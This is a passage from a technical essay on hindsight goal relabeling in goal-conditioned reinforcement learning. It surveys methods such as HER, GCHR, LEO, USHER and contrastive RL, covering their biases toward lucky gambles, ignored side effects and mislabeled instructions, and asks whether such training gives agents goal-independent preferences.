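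A relabeled goal identifies a task for which the episode can serve as an example, but it doesn't reveal the agent's aim. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) describes goal relabeling as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior by finding the reward that the behavior would best serve. Here, the reward rules out ending anywhere but the goal, so the only goal that fits an episode is its final state. For the bit-flipping episode, that is 001, although the agent's goal was 111. The inference also doesn't account for the quality of the path, since every path that ends in 001 fits equally well, even one with detours.

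The advice to train on many goals has limits. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trained agents on random subsets of 512 goals in Craftax, a game of gathering resources, making tools and exploring dungeons. In one comparison, every subset included making a stone pickaxe. Agents got better at that goal when they had more other goals to practice, and the researchers suggest that some of the others served as stepping stones. For most goals, however, a larger set made performance worse. An agent that updated only on its commanded goals did steadily worse on average as the set grew. Extra goals seem to help mainly when they are steps toward the goal that matters.

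### Choosing better goals for relabeling

HER produces a curriculum without anyone designing it. At first the agent reaches only easy goals, so it trains on those, and as it improves it reaches harder ones. But this curriculum may not lead toward the intended task. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pushing task in which every target is far from where the box starts. Early pushes leave the box near its starting position, and practice on those positions may do little to help the agent reach the distant targets.

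Their method selects achieved goals and issues them as commands in later episodes. It favors goals that the agent can already reach fairly well and that are close to the real targets. The justification is a lower bound:

V(real tasks) ≥ V(practice tasks) − L · D

V is the agent's average value over a set of tasks, D is the distance between the two sets, and L limits how quickly the value can change from one goal to a nearby one. If the practice tasks are easy and close to the real ones, the bound guarantees reasonable performance on the real ones. The bound assumes that values change smoothly between goals. This can fail at a wall, for example, where the agent may have to travel a long way between two nearby positions. On simulated robot tasks, Ren and colleagues report substantially better sample efficiency than with HER.

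More recent work changes the mapping m(s), which researchers normally fix before training. Some current benchmarks for offline learning set m(s) = s, so an agent that should place a cube must also match the position and velocity of its own arm in the example state. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) gives the agent a second input, a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the state matter. A state satisfies the goal if it matches the example closely enough on the marked parts. One visited state can therefore count as a success for many goals, such as having the cube in this position, the gripper in that position, or both.

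Tests of this approach used fixed sets of recorded experience and five learning algorithms. Average success on manipulation tasks was 24.5% with complete states as goals and 55.0% with this approach. A mapping chosen by hand for the official task reached 60.6%, but using a different kind of goal would require retraining. In a maze where the state contains little besides position, all three approaches scored between 47% and 48%, which supports the idea that the gain comes from ignoring irrelevant details. The same trained model could switch between kinds of goals, though it still performed poorly when a cube had to reach a specified position and orientation together.

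Goals can also be sentences. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot's failed attempts with instructions that match what the robot did.

### Hindsight regularization

HER adds relabeled samples to an otherwise ordinary learning algorithm. Other methods train the policy to imitate those samples directly, which is simpler but loses information. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that imitation treats a failed episode as a successful demonstration of a different goal and ignores the evidence that the actions were wrong for the original one. Its proposed method adds negative feedback about the original goal. HER keeps some of the evidence of failure because it also replays each episode with its original goal.

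Zhang and Stadie found that simply combining imitation with Q-learning performed worse than Q-learning alone. Imitation helped only when they restricted it to actions that, according to the Q-function, brought the agent closer to the goal.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, add two terms to the usual objective. The policy π is trained to maximize the average of

Q(s, a, g) + α log π(aₜ | sₜ, g′) − β KL( π_prior(· | s, g) ‖ π(· | s, g) )

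The first term is ordinary value maximization. The second is imitation, which raises the probability of the recorded action aₜ when the goal is an achieved goal g′. The third term is new and compares π with π_prior. The algorithm computes π_prior by taking goals that the agent visited in an episode, running a slightly older copy of the policy on each, and averaging the resulting action distributions. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and here it is large when π gives little probability to actions that are common in the average. The term is included because an action that leads to an intermediate goal may also eventually lead to the commanded one.

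Suppose the agent's goal in the corridor is the right exit, and a recorded episode went from B to A, back to B and on to C. At the first B, the best action is right for reaching C and left for reaching A, while either direction works equally well for returning to B. The average puts half its probability on stepping left. The third term therefore pulls the policy toward sometimes stepping left from B, while the first term pulls it toward stepping right.

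Lei and colleagues compared the method with HER on standard simulated robot tasks, using five seeds. SAC in the table is an algorithm of the same general type as DDPG, and GCHR builds on it.

| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Pick up a box | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Reach with a robot hand | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

These differences probably overstate GCHR's advantage at the end of training. Elsewhere in the paper, GCHR succeeds at pushing 99.5% of the time after training, so the table presumably reflects an earlier stage or an average over training. A separate measurement shows a smaller gain. To reach 45% success at pushing, DDPG with HER needed about 1.5 times as many training samples as GCHR (more than 6,000 versus about 4,000). When the researchers removed each new term in turn, the third proved more important than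 the imitation term.

The third term is also relevant to the agent's preferences, because it is designed to let other goals influence what the agent does under its current command. An action that serves many visited goals gets more weight in the average, so the term could in principle favor well-connected directions even when the command doesn't require them. This is not an unconditional drive, because the pull is toward goals the agent happened to visit, whether or not they are useful, and the value term opposes it wherever it would reduce success. Lei and colleagues gave the term a small weight (β = 0.2) and found that success rates rose, but they didn't check whether any pull toward other goals remained once the agent had mastered the task.

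### Updating on every goal at once

Kaelbling's all-goals updating used each transition to learn about every goal. With a neural network that takes the goal as an input, this requires a separate pass through the network for each goal, so most later methods, including HER, use each transition to learn about only a few goals. Matthews and colleagues avoid the separate passes by moving the goal from the input to the output. Their network, LEO (for "learning everything all at once"), takes only the state and outputs a Q-value for every combination of goal and action. For the corridor, with five goals and two actions, it would output ten numbers. After a step, a single pass updates the value of the chosen action for all five goals. To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest value for that goal.

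With 512 goals, LEO ran only 34% slower than training on one goal at a time. Relabeling every transition with all 512 goals was 264 times slower than LEO, too slow to include in the performance comparisons.

HER's success depended on the size and difficulty of the goal set. In a simpler version of Craftax with 136 goals, adding HER to the base algorithm worked better than adding LEO. In the full game, HER improved the base algorithm only slightly, while LEO improved it considerably. Craftax is difficult for HER because one state can satisfy many goals at once, so m(s) has no single value. The researchers adapted HER by relabeling with a mixture of random and achieved goals, and tested different mixtures to find the best one.

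LEO made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than its rivals on easy ones. Its network doesn't know which goal the agent is pursuing and has to spread its capacity across all of them. A second version, Dual LEO, therefore trains a conventional universal value function alongside it, and one variant chooses actions by a weighted average of the two:

0.3 × Q_LEO(s, a, g) + 0.7 × Q_UVF(s, a, g)

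For example, the conventional network never learned to collect coal when trained alone. LEO can learn from episodes in which the agent picks up coal while pursuing another goal, and it soon developed a rough policy for collecting coal on command. This policy gave the conventional network successful examples to learn from, and that network became much better at the task than LEO. Dual LEO outperformed both of its components in both versions of the game, but it still could not reach most of the 512 goals. After a billion steps, it made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and an iron one in almost none.

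LEO's value estimates also often diverged until the researchers restricted them to between 0 and 1, much as Schaul and colleagues had done in 2015. The method also needs a finite list of goals. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the target can be any point, the researchers laid a grid over the floor and sent the robot to the grid point nearest the target. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller maze and roughly tied with the best of them in the larger one. With continuous movement, the policy needs a separate update for each goal, which cut training speed by about 70% and removed much of LEO's speed advantage.

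An earlier paper, *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extended relabeling from goals to arbitrary tasks and found that a few carefully chosen relabels taught an agent more than many random ones. LEO avoids having to choose because each additional goal takes little extra computation. When Matthews and colleagues updated only a random subset of the goals at each step, LEO alone lost performance steadily as the subset shrank, while Dual LEO did about as well with 60% of the goals as with all of them.

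## Errors from luck, unnamed side effects and wrong labels

Hindsight relabeling picks the new goal after the outcome is known. This timing makes no difference if an action always has the same result, but if the result depends on chance, the agent may come to prefer a gamble to a route that works every time.

### A gamble that looks better than a sure thing

Suppose an agent has two ways to reach a goal g. A gamble takes one step and reaches g with probability 0.7; otherwise the attempt ends somewhere else. A safe route takes two steps and always reaches g. Arriving after T steps is worth γ^T, with γ = 0.9. (Earlier examples used γ^(T−1), but the extra factor of 0.9 applies to both routes and doesn't affect the comparison.) The gamble is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the safe route is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent should take the safe route.

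Now suppose the agent tries the gamble 100 times with g as its commanded goal. For each attempt, it stores the original transition and four copies relabeled with the state where the attempt ended.

| Outcome | Attempts | Originals labeled g | Relabeled copies labeled g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at g | 70 | 70 | 280 |
| Ends elsewhere | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The failed attempts also produce 120 relabeled copies, but those have other goals, so they don't count as evidence about g. Of the 380 transitions labeled g, 350 are successes, or 92%. Q-learning averages over these samples and estimates the gamble's value at 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.83. The safe route's estimate is still 0.81, since every copy of it succeeds, so the agent now prefers the gamble.

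More data won't help, because a million gambles would give the same 92%. If the gamble succeeds with probability p and the agent stores k relabeled copies per attempt, the apparent probability is (1 + k)p / (1 + kp). With k = 4, the agent wrongly prefers any gamble whose true probability is between about 0.64 and 0.9.

The error can get much larger when the commanded goals vary. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, take any environment with finitely many states and add one action, which moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there permanently. Say there are 100 states and the agent takes this action 10,000 times, with its commanded goals spread evenly over the states. For any goal g, about 100 of those jumps have g as the commanded goal, and about one of them lands on g. But about 100 of all the jumps land on g, whatever the command, and each adds four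 copies relabeled with g as the goal. The buffer then holds about 500 jumps labeled g, of which about 401 are successes. The action therefore appears to reach each goal about 80% of the time, when the true rate is 1%.

Blier and Ollivier prove that, once the values have settled, relabeling overestimates the value of the leap from every unfrozen state and for every goal. In their experiments, an agent trained with hindsight experience replay failed to learn when the leap was available, while a universal value function trained without relabeling succeeded.

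An agent that has made this mistake leaps no matter which goal it receives. That might pass the behavioral test for an unconditional drive, yet the leap takes the agent to a state from which it can reach nothing else. So making the same choice under every command isn't enough to show that an agent seeks control, because it may only have overvalued a gamble.

### Why deterministic environments are safe

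The mistake comes from the way the buffer selects its evidence. For a given state and action, the outcomes stored under the label g follow

P(s′ | s, a, label g) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × P(label g | s, a, s′)

The first factor on the right describes how the environment behaves. The second is the probability that a transition carries the label g, given its outcome, and relabeling makes this much higher for transitions that led to g. If s′ can take only one value, however, the second factor can't distort the distribution of next states. The agent trains on the transition more often under some labels than others, but the next state is always correct.

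Blier and Ollivier prove that if the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable from every starting state, the correct Q-function is a fixed point of the relabeled update, so on average training doesn't move the values away from it. They argue that this vindicates hindsight experience replay, since many simulated robot tasks are deterministic. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the correct values.

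Hindsight experience replay can tolerate some randomness. One of the paper's test environments resembles a continuous version of the bit-flipping problem, in which the agent nudges one coordinate at a time and random noise shifts its position after every move. Hindsight experience replay learned more efficiently there than the alternatives, as long as the freezing leap was absent. Small noise in every outcome affects all the options about equally. The bias becomes dangerous when the agent can choose between a risky action and a reliable one.

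Relabeling can also reward actions that had no influence on the outcome, without making any value wrong. If the robot's arm never touches the box, the box ends where it started, and every relabeled step counts as a success. The agent correctly learns that waving the arm leaves the box in place, but it learns nothing about pushing. Such samples can fill much of the buffer early in training.

### Correcting for luck

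One repair is to count lucky outcomes less. *USHER* (2022) attributes the problem to an update rule that underestimates the likelihood of bad outcomes, and corrects it with importance sampling, which weights each sample to correct for how it was selected. In the worked example, relabeling multiplied the number of successes by five and left the number of failures unchanged. Giving each success a weight of 1/5 restores the balance of 70 successes to 30 failures, and the estimate falls back to 0.63. In a larger problem, the right weights depend on how likely each outcome was, which the agent doesn't know at the start. *USHER* claims only that its correction is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that the bias approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

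Blier and Ollivier avoid the selection altogether by drawing the goal without looking at the outcome. In the version for tables, their algorithm, δ-DQN, takes a transition (s, a, s′) and an independent random goal g and makes two updates:

q(s, a, m(s)) ← q(s, a, m(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η [ γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) ]

Every state satisfies some goal, so the first line adds the reward for that goal directly instead of waiting for the agent to find it by chance. The second line passes values back from s′ and lowers them when s′ doesn't help the agent reach g. Leaps that miss g therefore lower the estimated value of leaping as often as they should. If the goals are equally likely, q is the ordinary value multiplied by the number of goals, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

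Removing the bias makes learning slower and noisier. δ-DQN beat the ordinary universal value function in the test environments and also handled the freezing leap. It learned to move a simulated robot arm to a target position but failed at pushing a box, which hindsight experience replay managed. Blier and Ollivier suggest that this is because the network has to represent values that are enormous near the goal and tiny elsewhere, and because a goal drawn at random usually has little to do with the transition it is paired with. They note that more relevant goals would help, but that it isn't obvious how to choose them without bringing the bias back.

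*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) addresses a different bias in relabeling. A relabeled transition pairs the new goal with an action the agent chose for the old one, and the policy might never have chosen that action if given the new goal. To push the policy toward the recorded actions, *ARCHER* makes the rewards on relabeled transitions numerically higher than those on original ones, for example by halving the penalties.

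They tested this on two simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-joint arm to a target, and flicking a spinner so that its tip pointed at a target. Compared with standard relabeling, agents learned faster when hindsight rewards were higher and more slowly when they were lower. This held both with penalties of −1 and with rewards of 1. Raising the hindsight reward means shrinking the penalty in the first case but enlarging the reward in the second, so the benefit is less likely to have come only from a larger effective learning rate. In some tests, standard relabeling eventually caught up.

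These results are not evidence that the method corrects for luck. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it. Simulated arms of this kind are also usually deterministic, in which case the relabeled update has no bias to remove. In the gamble example with rewards of 0 and 1, a multiplier of 2 for relabeled rewards and 0.5 for original ones multiplies the estimates for both routes by 1.7, so the gamble stays ahead. Lanka and Wu may have found a useful way to speed up learning, but I would not say it corrects hindsight bias as Blier and Ollivier use the term.

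### Errors from using several recorded steps at once

The action mismatch does matter when an algorithm uses more than one recorded step at a time. To spread values back from the goal faster, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced multi-step hindsight experience replay*, relabel n consecutive steps and add up their rewards before consulting the learned values:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, π(sₙ, g), g)

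The value being estimated specifies only the first action. The agent took the later actions at the time, perhaps under an older policy and a different command.

Suppose the agent in the corridor once stepped from B to C, back to B, and to C again, and the relabeled goal is the right exit. With the last step into the exit worth 1, as in the earlier examples, stepping right from B is worth 0.9. A one-step target gives this value. The three-step target gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 because it includes the detour from C back to B. The corridor is deterministic, so luck does not cause this error. Yang and colleagues show the bias both in theory and in experiments.

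Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study off-policy bias in deterministic environments to exclude hindsight bias. In their tasks the agent has to stay at the goal, so a puck that slides across the target doesn't count. Shooting bias is their term for the error that builds up on the way to the goal, and shifting bias is the error that builds up among states at the goal. Shifting bias also spreads backward and distorts the values of all the states that lead to the goal.

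Wu and Chen also point out that the bias can help when the recorded path was better than what the current policy would do, because the multi-step target then moves the estimate in the right direction sooner. Their method therefore favors the higher targets for each action and limits the error that accumulates at the goal. They report that it works even with ten-step targets and generally outperforms standard relabeling and earlier multi-step methods. But favoring high targets is only safe when outcomes are certain, because in a random environment the highest targets would tend to come from the luckiest attempts, and the preference for gambles could return.

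### What the goal leaves out

An agent with accurate values can still do damage. If m(s) returns only the position of a box, then every state with the box on the target is an equal success, even if a nearby vase is broken. Suppose the agent can push the box straight through the vase in two steps or go around it in three. If arrival after T steps is worth γ^T and γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.81 and 0.73. An agent with perfect values therefore breaks the vase, because hitting it would matter only if it delayed the box.

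Relabeling adds to this problem because it marks careless pushes as complete successes at putting the box wherever it ended up. More experience can't correct the problem, since the reward is the same for both final states. One response is to penalize the agent for making other states harder to reach, which is one of the later uses of goal-reaching values.

Correct goal-reaching values also omit what happens to the agent after it reaches the goal. An attempt is valued only up to arrival, so a final state in which the agent is stuck is worth as much as one from which it could go anywhere. Keeping options open adds value only before arrival, when it makes reaching the goal faster or more likely.

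Using complete states as goals would make the vase count, but so would every irrelevant detail of the robot's arm. The goal-set method of Vélez García and colleagues, in which the user marks the features that matter, offers a middle way. With qᵢ equal to 1 for a marked feature and 0 for any other, a state s′ satisfies the example state g if

(1/n) Σ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of marked features and ε is a tolerance. A user who cares about the vase can mark its position as well as the box's. A push that knocks the vase over then still succeeds at "box here" but fails at "box here, vase there."

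The average gains on manipulation tasks were large, but the detailed results show where such a remedy would work less well. In one test, the researchers gave a single trained model seven kinds of goals for a robot arm and a cube, with 100 attempts at each kind, and compared it with a model trained on complete states.

| Features that had to match | Complete state as goal | Marked features as goal |
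|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Cube position, in the air | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The method did worst on goals that specified both the cube's position and its rotation, and the model trained on complete states did better on them. Adding conditions didn't always cause such a drop, since the method did well on the gripper goals. But "put the box here and leave the vase alone" is a combined goal about objects, the type the method handled worst. The researchers suggest that limited data or interference between the marked features may explain the drop.

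The method also made two of the five learning algorithms much worse at steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Their success rates fell from 82% to 54% and from 61% to 30%. Two others improved, one from 18% to 44%, and the fifth hardly changed.

The seven-goal test did not measure side effects. An attempt counted as a success as soon as the marked features matched, even if the cube moved away afterward. The agent still has no incentive to protect an unmarked vase. It can learn to protect the vase only if someone thinks to mark it, the state includes it, and the training data contain enough examples of moving the box without disturbing it. A cautious user could mark every feature, but the goal would then be a complete state again.

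### When the goal is a sentence

If goals are coordinates, a program can read the achieved goal off the state. But when a robot follows instructions given as sentences, its records don't list the instructions it happened to satisfy. A person or program has to infer one from the video and may get it wrong.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* gives this job to a large pretrained vision-language model, which takes video and text as input and produces text. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, the type of model that controls the robot.) The robot's model learns by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It makes several attempts at the same instruction, eight in the simulated experiments, and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight fail, none is above average and the robot learns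 nothing. Relabeling gives such a group another use:

1. The method considers only groups with an average success below 0.8, since the others already provide a useful signal.
2. It picks one failed attempt and shows the labeling model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes a short instruction describing what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot never visibly touched an object.
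3. In a separate query, the model checks all the attempts in the group against the new instruction. It scores each as a success (1), a failure (0) or unsure (0.5).
4. Training uses these scores alongside the original ones, with a cap on the relabeled part of the objective so that a few bad labels can't dominate.

The third step offers some protection against luck as well as false labels. Standard relabeling would use only the one attempt in which the tape happened to fall into the bowl as evidence about that goal. The third step also counts the other seven attempts as failures under the same instruction. GRPO scores attempts relative to the group's average, so an action that all eight shared gets roughly no net credit for one lucky result.

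The mismatch that worried Lanka and Wu, here between the instruction the robot acted on and the one it trains on, is a real problem for this kind of algorithm because the algorithm adjusts action probabilities directly. An exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, then multiplies the ratios for every step so far. The typical ratio was 0.94, but over long attempts the typical product shrank to about 2 in a trillion. The method corrects only for the current step, which introduces a small bias. With the full correction, the robot learned less well than with no relabeling at all.

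In simulation, the researchers used familiar scenes with altered instructions, so the robot began with a low success rate. Relabeling took about 6 rounds of training to match the best performance of plain GRPO, which took 30. On a physical robot arm, they tested a single task, chosen so that the initial model never succeeded, which was putting a green container in a bowl. After 160 training attempts, the robot succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% without.

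Learning slowed when the researchers removed any one of the list of objects, the option to answer "Nothing" or the option to be unsure. Relabeling every group worked worse than relabeling only the less successful ones. A smaller labeling model kept most of the benefit. These comparisons measure how quickly the robot learned, but not how often the labels were right. The same model writes the instruction and checks it, so if it wrongly detects the gripper touching a cup, it may well repeat the mistake when it checks.

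In another test, a simulated robot trained to close a microwave, a task at which it initially always failed. With correct pairings between attempts and instructions, its success rate reached 94%. When the instructions were shuffled among the groups of attempts, with the attempts and scores unchanged, the success rate fell to 0%. Assigning random scores to otherwise useless groups also helped very little. The robot benefits from learning which words go with which behavior, and it loses that benefit when the labels are continually wrong.

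The microwave experiment also bears on whether practice on other goals leaves a lasting preference. Relabeling rewarded the robot for handling a mug under instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave." When the command was to close the microwave, mug-directed behavior still dropped to 0% as success rose. If the reward had created a general preference for the mug, the robot should have kept reaching for it. On the physical robot, the initial model often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of the instruction, and relabeling tied that habit to instructions about tape. In both cases, the labels seem to have made behavior depend more on the command. However, the evidence covers only one mug and one roll of tape, and neither is the sort of broadly useful state that an unconditional drive would favor.

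Relabeling longer behavior requires longer descriptions. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, train agents to follow written directions through simulated buildings. When an agent strays from the intended route, the original directions no longer describe what it sees. A vision-language model then writes new directions for the whole path, following the style of one human-written example, and the agent trains to imitate its own path when given those directions.

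The safeguard here is a weight. An automatic score compares the video as a whole with the text as a whole, and also checks whether the landmarks in the text appear in individual frames. The training objective is

L = L_expert + λ L_hindsight

where λ is that score, so a poorly matched description has less influence. On two standard navigation benchmarks, Kim and colleagues report competitive results with only a fraction of the expert demonstrations that other methods use.

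The score is better for detecting directions that mention a nonexistent sofa than directions that include a wrong turn. It is based on an average over the frames and a search for landmarks in them, so reversing the video wouldn't change it. Directions that mention the right landmarks in the wrong order could therefore keep much of their weight. Like other methods that imitate relabeled episodes, this one also copies detours.

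## Goal-reaching learned without rewards, and the exploration it produces

Contrastive reinforcement learning keeps hindsight relabeling but drops the reward and the Bellman update. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present the method as evidence that relabeling can be a learning algorithm in its own right. Among goal-reaching methods, its agents look most as if they had a drive of their own, because they explore widely for thousands of episodes before their first success without being rewarded for it.

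### Telling real futures from random ones

The method trains a critic, a network that scores actions. It has the two-embedding design of universal value functions, with one embedding φ(s, a) for a state and action and another ψ(g) for a goal. The score is their dot product, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g). Training works as follows:

1. Pick a stored state and action (s, a) at random.
2. Draw a positive example, which is a state the agent reached later in the same episode. The number of steps to look ahead is random, and each extra step is less likely by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, the average is about 100 steps.
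3. Draw negative examples, which are later states from other, randomly chosen parts of the buffer. In a batch of 256 pairs, the positive example for each pair can serve as a negative for the other 255.
4. Adjust φ and ψ so that the positive example gets a higher score and the negatives get lower ones.

The simplest version treats this as a yes-or-no question and maximizes

log σ( f(s, a, g⁺) ) + log( 1 − σ( f(s, a, g⁻) ) )

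where g⁺ is the positive example, g⁻ is a negative one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability.

A short calculation shows what the critic learns. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that a future state drawn as in step 2 is g, and let ρ(g) be how often g turns up among the future states in the buffer as a whole. If positives and negatives are equally common, the odds that g really followed (s, a) are p(g | s, a) / ρ(g). The best possible classifier sets e^f equal to those odds. Now define the reward for g as 1 − γ times the probability of being at g on the next step. The discounted sum of those rewards is exactly p(g | s, a), so this probability is a Q-value, and

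f(s, a, g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

Suppose that, in the corridor, the right exit makes up 30% of the sampled futures after a step right from B, 10% after a step left, and 20% overall. The scores are log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 for right and log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 for left, so an agent commanded to take the right exit steps right. If the right exit made up only 2% of futures overall, both scores would rise by 2.3 and the agent would still step right. Scores for different goals are harder to compare, because a rarely visited goal gets a high score partly for being rare. Averaging values over goals therefore requires adding log ρ(g) back to each score first.

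This Q differs from the values in earlier sections. It counts time spent at the goal, so it favors arriving and staying, whereas the 2015 definition rewarded an arrival only once. It also describes the behavior recorded in the buffer, whatever goals the agent was pursuing, rather than the behavior of an agent trying to reach g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that acting on these scores still improves the policy, up to a bounded error, if the states and actions fit in a table, the critic is optimal, and the algorithm discards episodes that would have been much more or less likely under the achieved goal than under the commanded one. They left out the discarding step in their main experiments because it sometimes hurt performance, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

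However, the critic avoids the bias toward lucky gambles. In the earlier example, the gamble's 30 failures would also supply positive examples, each paired with the state where the attempt ended, so g's share of the gamble's outcomes would stay at 70% instead of rising to 92%.

The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for goals drawn at random from the buffer. In the 2022 tests, which used five seeds per task, the hardest task with exact positions as input was moving a block from one bin to another with a robot arm, and only this method solved it. With camera images as input, the method succeeded less than half the time at that task and at pushing an object, but the other methods, including hindsight relabeling with a standard algorithm, made no progress on either.

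### A preference that the loss can't detect

Many versions of the method replace the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one, called InfoNCE. The critic receives one state and action along with N candidate futures, of which g₁ is the real one, and training maximizes

log [ exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

Adding some number c(s, a) to the critic's score for every goal multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp c(s, a). This factor cancels, so the loss stays the same. But the agent's behavior can change completely, because the agent compares the scores of different actions, and c(s, a) may differ between them.

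Take the agent in B again and assume that the left exit's figures mirror those for the right exit:

| Action from B | Score if the goal is the right exit | Score if the goal is the left exit |
|---|---|---|
| Step right | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Step left | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Step left, with c = 2 added | 1.31 | 2.41 |

With the extra 2, the agent steps left whichever exit it is commanded to take, and the loss does not change. A dot product can easily represent such an offset. If one entry of ψ(g) equals 1 for every goal, the matching entry of φ(s, a) can hold c(s, a).

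This has the same form as the unconditional drive given earlier, V(s, g) + λU(s), except that the extra term scores actions as well as states. The loss permits such a preference, but nothing in it makes c favor useful or controllable states over, for example, stepping left. A network could still end up with a nonzero c because of its initialization or the way it generalizes, and plain InfoNCE would never correct it.

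Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that the best-scoring action might then not be the one most likely to reach the goal, so they added a penalty:

0.01 × ( log Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )²

For a correct critic, exp f is p(g | s, a) / ρ(g), and the average of this ratio over goals drawn from ρ is Σ ρ(g) · p(g | s, a) / ρ(g) = 1. The sum over N such goals is therefore about N, and its logarithm about log N, for every state and action. Adding an offset c(s, a) to f changes the logarithm to log N + c(s, a). The penalty vanishes when c(s, a) = −log N for every state and action, and because this offset is the same for every action, it doesn't change their ranking. The rest of the loss doesn't depend on c, so in principle even a penalty weight of 0.01 should be enough to determine it. In practice, batches and training time are finite, so small differences in c between actions might remain.

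The yes-or-no loss avoids this problem because it fixes each score separately. "Backward" InfoNCE, which trains the model to identify which of several state-action pairs led to a given goal, avoids it too, because an offset c(s, a) changes the loss. Only an offset that depends on the goal alone cancels, and that is harmless because it raises the scores of all actions equally. The method in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the backward loss, keeps the penalty, and scores actions by the distance between the two embeddings instead of a dot product. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which introduced the software that this method uses, compares several losses and similarity measures and notes that researchers have not agreed on the best measure.

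### One hard goal and no rewards

Researchers usually give the agent a range of practice goals, some easier than others. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave the agent the same goal in every episode, a single observation of the finished task. They expected this to fail because the critic can't meaningfully score a goal the agent has never come near, and the algorithm has no bonus for exploring.

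The experiments used five seeds on each of four tasks, three with a simulated robot arm and one in a maze. They also included a policy that chose actions at random, run for 75 million steps on each robot task and 40 million in the maze, to measure how difficult the tasks were.

| Task | Successes of the random policy | Trials before the agent's first success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
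| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

The agent with one goal also did considerably better on all four tasks than an agent that practiced on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Several other algorithms, including one with hindsight relabeling and one with a dense reward, rarely reached the single goal. The one exception, a method that proposes its own intermediate goals, made progress in the maze.

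Before their first success on the robot tasks, the agents learned to move the hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Some of what they did had no obvious connection to the goal. One agent flipped the lid over by punching it, another pushed the block far away in an arbitrary direction, and a third knocked the peg against the box. Liu and colleagues describe some of this behavior as playful.

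As the agents began to succeed, they explored less. The researchers divided the workspace into small cells and counted how many the object had ever been in. The count leveled off early on the lid and peg tasks, where agents became reliable early, and only near the end of training on the bin task, where they became reliable late. The count has to level off eventually because there are only so many cells, but that wouldn't explain why the timing matched the rise in success.

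The study's title is a little misleading. The agent collected data for a single goal, but each update trained the policy on many goals drawn from the buffer, as in ordinary contrastive learning. Training the policy on the hard goal alone made performance worse when the data came from single-goal episodes, and helped slightly when the data came from episodes with varied commands. Practice on other achieved goals therefore seems to be part of why the method works, much as varied goals helped hindsight experience replay.

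Exploration with one goal was no longer effective when Liu and colleagues used a single network that took the state, action and goal as one joined input, so the separate embeddings matter. They cut the batch size from 256 to 32 for both designs in this comparison because the joined network needed too much memory. In another test, they commanded an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent seemed to head toward it, got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored. The researchers had no clear theory of why the exploration happens.

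### Why the agent wanders

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a follow-up study, supplies much of the missing theory. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues argue that the agent tends to move toward states whose embeddings are similar to the goal's, and that training keeps changing which states those are.

The first step is to find a hidden reward in the score. Training pulls φ(s, a) toward the embeddings of the states that follow (s, a), so the researchers assume that it ends up equal to their average. They prove versions of this assumption for special cases, such as episodes that have no states in common. Substituting the average into the score gives

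φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g) ]

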